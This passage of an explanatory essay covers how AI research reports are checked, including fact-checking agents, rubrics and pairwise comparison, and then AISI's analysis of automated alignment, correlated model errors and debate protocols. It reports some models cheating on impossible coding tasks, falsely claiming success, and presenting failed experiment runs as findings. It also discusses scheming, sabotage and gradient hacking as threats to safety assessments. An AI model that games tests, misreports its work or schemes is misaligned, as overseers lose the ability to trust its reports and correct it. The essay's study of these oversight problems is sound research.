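Part of the improvement could have come from the agent making the specialists more suspicious, since most of the test claims were false and rejecting more of them would have raised the score. Suspicion can't explain all of it, because rejecting every claim would have scored 84% and the specialists scored 90.9%. But they could have reached 90.9% by catching all 120 planted errors and wrongly rejecting 13 of the 23 true claims. The paper reports only the total score, not the separate figures for true and false claims that would settle this. The experiment also had no comparison group that took a second look without an agent,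 so some of the gain may have come from looking twice.

A good argument for a wrong verdict might also mislead an expert. Huang and colleagues report how often this happened, in percentages that match the first audit round. Converted into numbers of test claims, they are:

| Before the audit | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right, agent right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
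| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert wrong, agent wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent led the experts to abandon a correct verdict on 4 of 23 claims (17%) and to correct a wrong one on 32 of 40. If the experts had adopted all the agent's verdicts, they would have judged 104 claims correctly instead of 115, so they were doing more than following it.

The audit left mistakes that are harder to find. Before it, the experts had mislabeled 56 claims, and the agent made the same mistake on 16 of them. Afterwards, the experts had 28 wrong, and the agent shared 20 of those mistakes. The same agent will never challenge those 20, because a claim is audited only when the agent disagrees with its label. Finding them depends on using an agent that makes different mistakes.

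These numbers are also for the weakest of the three agents. A stronger agent is wrong less often, but it may argue more convincingly when it is wrong. Huang and colleagues told the experts that both people and agents make mistakes, and didn't reveal how good each agent was. A council employee who reads a confident verdict from a well-known product might question it less.

### An agent that reads whole documents

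The stronger agents in the audits were two versions of DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built for this purpose. It judges one sentence at a time, but first reads the whole report to understand what the sentence refers to. It then plans several searches, collects documents and has a cheaper model summarise them. Because a summary may leave out the deciding detail, the agent also asks specific questions about each document. If the evidence is still insufficient, it runs one more round of searches before giving its verdict and reasons.

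DeepFact-Eval gave the correct verdict on 83.4% of the DeepFact test claims. SAFE, the older checker based on Google Search, did so on 55.9%. Roughly 60% of the claims were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have done better than SAFE.

Accuracy alone hides how the checkers differ. The paper also gives their precision and recall, from which one can work out approximate catch rates and false-alarm rates:

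| Checker | Correct verdicts | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | about 80% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | about 22% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | about 77% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | about 80% | 8% |

With the same underlying model, SAFE caught at least as many unsupported claims as DeepFact-Eval. DeepFact-Eval did better only because it raised far fewer false alarms. SAFE tends to reject a claim when no search result states it directly, but the evidence for a claim in a research report is often scattered across a long document. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that Huang and colleagues turned into a checker, instead accepted almost any claim for which it found material on the same topic.

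In a report with 294 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones, SAFE would flag about 175 of the supported claims, and DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 would flag about 24. A person could look up 24 false alarms, but would gain little from a list that covers more than half the report. Both checkers would probably raise fewer false alarms on easier claims than on these hard ones.

The size of DeepFact-Eval's lead is still uncertain, because experts revised the answer key after reading its arguments. Wherever those arguments misled them, the key now counts DeepFact-Eval's mistake as correct. The experts never saw arguments for SAFE's verdicts. DeepFact-Eval is probably still the better checker, because no rival beat it on the hidden test claims, whose answers the audits could not change.

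Tests on other collections avoid part of this problem. DeepFact-Eval matched the existing labels for 84.6% of claims in SciFact, which covers scientific papers, but for only 55% in ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. Huang and colleagues then had experts judge 30 of the disputed ExpertQA claims without seeing either verdict, and the experts agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. This is better evidence of the agent's accuracy than the audits provide, because its arguments could not sway the experts. However, the experts could use other AI tools, which may make some of the same mistakes.

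Checking one claim with the GPT-4.1 version costs $1.16, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the cost to about $63 but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

### Omissions and weighting

Even a perfect claim checker can only examine what a report contains. Sampling claims by importance doesn't catch omissions either, because it rates how much each claim matters to the report's own conclusion. If the council's report never mentions the new power connection, it won't be on the list of claims, so no one can rate its importance.

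A checker can find an omission only by comparing the report with something outside it, such as a list of points that a good answer should cover. Wang and colleagues had a model write such a list for each task. It scores every report on coverage, insight, clarity and how well the report follows instructions, and adds one to three qualities specific to the task. For a comparison of policies in different countries, for instance, it added the usefulness of the chosen indicators. The model then breaks each quality into criteria, gives each criterion a score from 1 to 10 and calculates a weighted average. With W for the weight of a quality, w for the weight of a criterion within it, and s for the score,

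quality score = sum over qualities of W × (sum over criteria of w × s)

Every system scored lower on the task-specific qualities than on its overall average. A report can be clear and cover its topic broadly, yet lack the comparison the reader asked for.

The quality scores were almost unrelated to the shares of correct statements. Manus had the highest share of correct statements but came second to last on quality, while Claude came second on quality and second to last on correct statements. Across all nine systems, the rank correlation between the two measures is −0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. This is a rough figure because there are only nine systems, but it gives no reason to use either measure as a proxy for the other.

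Wang and colleagues didn't compare the quality scores with human judgements, so it's unclear whether the scores are right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring and ranked Google's own research system first. Simple favouritism is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-5 gave much lower scores but nearly the same ranking, with only two neighbouring systems swapped. But the two models' scores could still reflect preferences that readers don't share.

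### Comparing two reports

Comparing a report with another on the same question can also reveal omissions. If a rival report discusses the depot's power connection, readers can easily see that the council's report leaves it out. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines such comparisons with checklists. It has 40 tasks and 1,099 criteria, which models drafted from existing benchmarks and people revised. For 776 of the criteria, a model grades each report separately, for example on whether it gives the assumptions behind a spending estimate. For the other 323, the model compares two reports, mainly on their reasoning, synthesis and readability.

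For the comparison, software turns each report into a graph that links claims, conditions and conclusions to the passages behind them. This lets the judge, GPT-5.5, inspect the reasoning that led to a report's conclusion. The judge compares each pair of reports twice, with the order reversed the second time, because some models favour whichever text comes first. It can also call another model to look up a claim that might change the verdict.

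People compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which systems had written them, and the method agreed with their overall preference on 69 pairs (86%). It missed all seven ties and picked the opposite winner in the other four disagreements. Asking GPT-5.5 directly which report was better matched people's preference on 67 pairs, so the more elaborate method's two-pair advantage could easily be chance.

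Expert rubrics, lists of scoring criteria written by specialists or taken from their reports, did worse in this test. They come with 34 of the 40 tasks. When Wu and colleagues scored the reports with the original benchmarks' methods, the scores matched only 51 of the 80 preferences. This is weak evidence against the criteria themselves, because the original methods used different judge models and mostly graded one report at a time. Two reports may both meet an expert's requirements even though readers clearly prefer one.

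Agreement was lowest on the quality of evidence, at 47 of 80 pairs. Leaving the fact-check results out of the scores didn't change the overall agreement. This may be because people who compare two long reports seldom look up the sources, so factual errors hardly affect which one they prefer. If so, a method can agree closely with readers and still reward a persuasive report that contains false claims.

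Wu and colleagues also tested whether their method detects changes in a report's quality. They had an AI system edit each of 40 reports to produce a better version, a worse version and one of equal quality. People confirmed that the edits had the intended effect. The method correctly identified 32 of the 40 better versions but only 19 of the 40 worse ones. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same reports to choose the threshold for a tie.

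Comparing two reports also can't show which points both leave out, but their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many there are. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. Suppose one report makes 20 relevant points, another makes 15, and 12 appear in both. The second report contains 60% of the first one's points. If it also contains about 60% of all relevant points, there are about 25 in total. Together the reports cover 23, so about two are missing. If both agents used the same search engine and overlooked the same sources, the real number of missing points is higher.

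### Picking out the key findings

Even with good criteria, an average score can hide an important omission. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis released in June 2026, gives models long projects with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *new benchmark exposes how badly ai struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model tested, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. A reader would find those omissions harder to notice because the rest of the work looks complete.

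Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work, where its staff know what a good result looks like. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models did 65% of the job. They may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

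In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A claim checker with access to the data would confirm that 22% of the runs had failed. To see that the conclusion was wrong, it would also have to check the experiment's settings and find that the token limit had caused the failures.

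Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings and tended to stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model asked to review its own report may therefore approve the choices that most need a second opinion.

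## A safety assessment built from many studies

AI developers may soon ask AI agents whether the next, more capable model is safe to deploy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines what could go wrong. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

The plan they examine works in rounds. The current agent and human researchers carry out many studies of the next agent, then combine them into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the next agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. A mistake in one round can therefore lead to an unsafe agent helping with the next assessment.

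The plan would fail if the agents sabotaged the research or if the researchers found no way to make the next agent safe, though in the second case they would know it. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and argue that, even without any intent to deceive, agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment.

### Errors that survive review

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without such criteria fuzzy. People can still judge many fuzzy tasks well. Almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, even though nobody can define exactly what makes it one. Their argument concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea only after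 an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

Judging whether a powerful model is safe is probably a task of this kind. Researchers can't test a possibly dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the model in question. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake about the aether, but a developer that wrongly concludes a model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

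Human reviewers catch some errors, but developers also train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 studies contain errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 20 contain errors that reviewers never catch. Reviewers flag 90 studies and miss 30 flawed ones. Training then eliminates nine-tenths of the errors reviewers can see. Reviewers flag only 9 studies, so the agents appear ten times as reliable, but 21 flawed studies still get through. The reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 75% to 30%, although they are as careful as before.

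Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make. In the paper's example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also produce more studies than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may be too hard to follow.

The evidence that reviewers will miss agents' errors is still indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models misreport their work under pressure. But people caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

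### Ten studies with one blind spot

Even if every study is sound, combining them can go wrong. Suppose ten studies test for signs of scheming, and each would miss a real problem 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false. If it is false, none of them can detect the problem. The chance that n studies all miss it is then

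0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ

| Number of studies | All miss the problem, if independent | All miss it, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

After the third study, more of the same kind hardly help, and even a thousand could not bring the figure below 5%. Adding one study that doesn't depend on the assumption would reduce it to about 1%, because that study would catch the problem in four out of five of the cases that the others miss.

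The shared assumption has just as large an effect on the final estimate. Suppose the researchers start with a 20% probability that the next model is scheming, all ten studies find nothing, and the studies never raise false alarms. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability to about one in 40 million if the researchers treat the studies as independent, but only to about one in 80 if they account for the shared assumption.

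Comparing the studies in pairs would not reveal the danger, because the correlation between any two studies' misses is only about 0.17 in this example. Researchers can't measure the 5% by counting past failures either, because the assumption may have held for every earlier model and fail for the first time with the next one. Without knowing how the misses depend on one another, they could say only that the chance of all ten studies missing the problem is between zero and 20%.

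Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume a particular theory of why AI assistants behave like human characters. They also say the dependence between studies can change suddenly. Many studies might rule out gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training, and they would all fail together if the next model learned to do it. Studies can also fail together because the agents have the same weights and training data, or because the human reviewers have the same biases.

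### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured how much different models' errors overlap, mostly on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

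Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so even models with nothing in common would agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. But the cause of the overlap doesn't matter to someone using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked an answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

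Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. In a test with two options per question, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and they are wrong together on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to every option.

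Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. After the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, so the results could differ for long research papers.

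A panel of models has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine verdicts carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason first made their errors slightly more correlated.

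Some of those "errors" are debatable, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. Panels of people did better, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but the comparison favours them because a bias that most of them shared would count as the correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on questions with a definite answer and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

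One possible remedy is to take the checker from another company, as Han suggested for a series of gates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

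A more accurate checker can be a better choice than one that is merely different. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula for two correlated steps gives a 9.8% chance that both accept a given false claim. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and reducing each checker's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

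Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite separately, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In a safety assessment, it would miss two models that consistently agree on the wrong reading of an experiment.

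### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Another way to supervise difficult work is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. One debater splits a claim into smaller ones, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the person can judge. Researchers hoped the person would only have to check a tiny part of a huge argument, because a capable opponent would lead them to the flaw.

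In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of this method with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

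The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be the product of two primes, although nobody has published them. A dishonest debater says the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also find the factors, and so break a well-known code.

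Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest side can give a proof that is visibly easier to check. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater builds one by picking a plausible statement that would support the wrong answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, then defending it the same way. After many rounds, the argument probably contains several false statements that each sound like something an honest expert would say.

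Checking individual steps gives little protection against this. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a single flaw, a judge who checks 100 random steps without error still has a 90% chance of missing the flaw. The honest debater can only say that there is a flaw somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument of the same length, and the judge would see almost the same debate.

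Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust two kinds of argument: those small enough for people to check for flaws, and those that fail only if they contain many flaws. This is a serious obstacle to using debate for safety assessments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for example, depends on a form of debate that avoids the problem.

### Debating with probabilities

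In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a form of debate between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob gives each a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

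In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of the two statements a probability of 50%. Alice needs both to be true, so these probabilities are too low to support her conclusion. To win, she would have to show which statement Bob has underestimated, but she doesn't know where the factors are either. Her guesses are no better than coin flips, so on average she gains nothing by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities using not much more computation than Alice.

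However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by assigning slightly too low a probability to many of their steps. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of stability. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 meet both conditions. If the claim doesn't meet this standard, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are incorrect or don't support the claim. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one of these by checking a paper at random, and about a 95% chance if he checks ten. But if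 Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, one bad paper is enough to remove the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

In the new protocol, Bob wins if he can show that Alice's argument is this fragile. Otherwise, he picks one of her smaller claims to examine further. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without assuming more about how human judgement works.

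Neither protocol solves the problem of the ten studies. A rule that accepts a model as safe if six of ten studies hold up would look stable, but if the judge also believes the false assumption, they will approve every study that Bob picks. The theory assumes that the human verdict at the end of a debate is correct. AISI lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate and has asked researchers for protocols that can withstand it. Irving, who helped invent debate and co-wrote the prover-estimator paper, also co-wrote the paper on automated alignment, which states that existing protocols can't yet combine correlated evidence.

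It is also unclear whether AI systems can learn to debate in this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The estimator did not learn to give reliable probabilities, and the 1-billion-parameter prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the 3-billion-parameter prover split a claim into parts that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation. Their models were small, their debates were short, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

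### Mapping and condensing the evidence

A more direct way to deal with shared assumptions is to write them down. Engineers who assess safety sometimes use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which others. For the ten studies, the network would contain a single node for the assumption, with an arrow to each study. It would give the correct 5%, and it would also show that doubling the chance that the assumption is false doubles the chance that all ten studies miss the problem.

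The network can include only assumptions that someone has thought of, and people still have to estimate the probabilities. With hundreds of studies, the diagram could become too complicated to review.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the number of studies instead. An agent would periodically condense a large collection of studies into a few new ones. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the new studies would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. People would then have far less to check and fewer dependencies to model. But if most of the original studies share a mistake, a condensed version that repeats it will score better than one that corrects it. Having an agent select the most important existing studies has a similar weakness, since people would have to trust its choice.

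When a hard judgement is split into parts, some parts will still call for judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the next real model. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps whenever people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

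### How much of the research can people evaluate?

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued more hopefully that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating because experiments and formal proofs give them feedback. He was less optimistic about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. But agents could first do a huge amount of the experimental work, including research into better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

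For example, researchers could train an agent on problems that people can judge easily, then test it on somewhat harder ones that people can still judge. If it does well, the researchers have some evidence about how it will do on problems that people can't judge. Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want to automate other sciences will face many of the same difficulties. He warns that the plan could still fail, especially if the agents are scheming or if developers don't allow enough time.

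The two positions differ mainly on how much experiments can settle. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine experiment involves many judgement calls. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how realistic the test should be and how to interpret the results. People can confirm a flaw that the agent points out, but they can't easily confirm that it has found them all. The test with harder problems also has a gap, because an agent that has learned what is correct and one that has learned what looks correct to people will both do well on every problem that people can judge.

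Carlsmith's approach could still help with the ten studies, because experiments can test a shared assumption. If a test exposes a false assumption 80% of the time and never rejects a true one, a pass lowers the chance that the assumption is false from 5% to about 1%, and the chance that all ten studies miss a real problem also falls. Researchers can run that test only if someone has noticed that the studies depend on the assumption.
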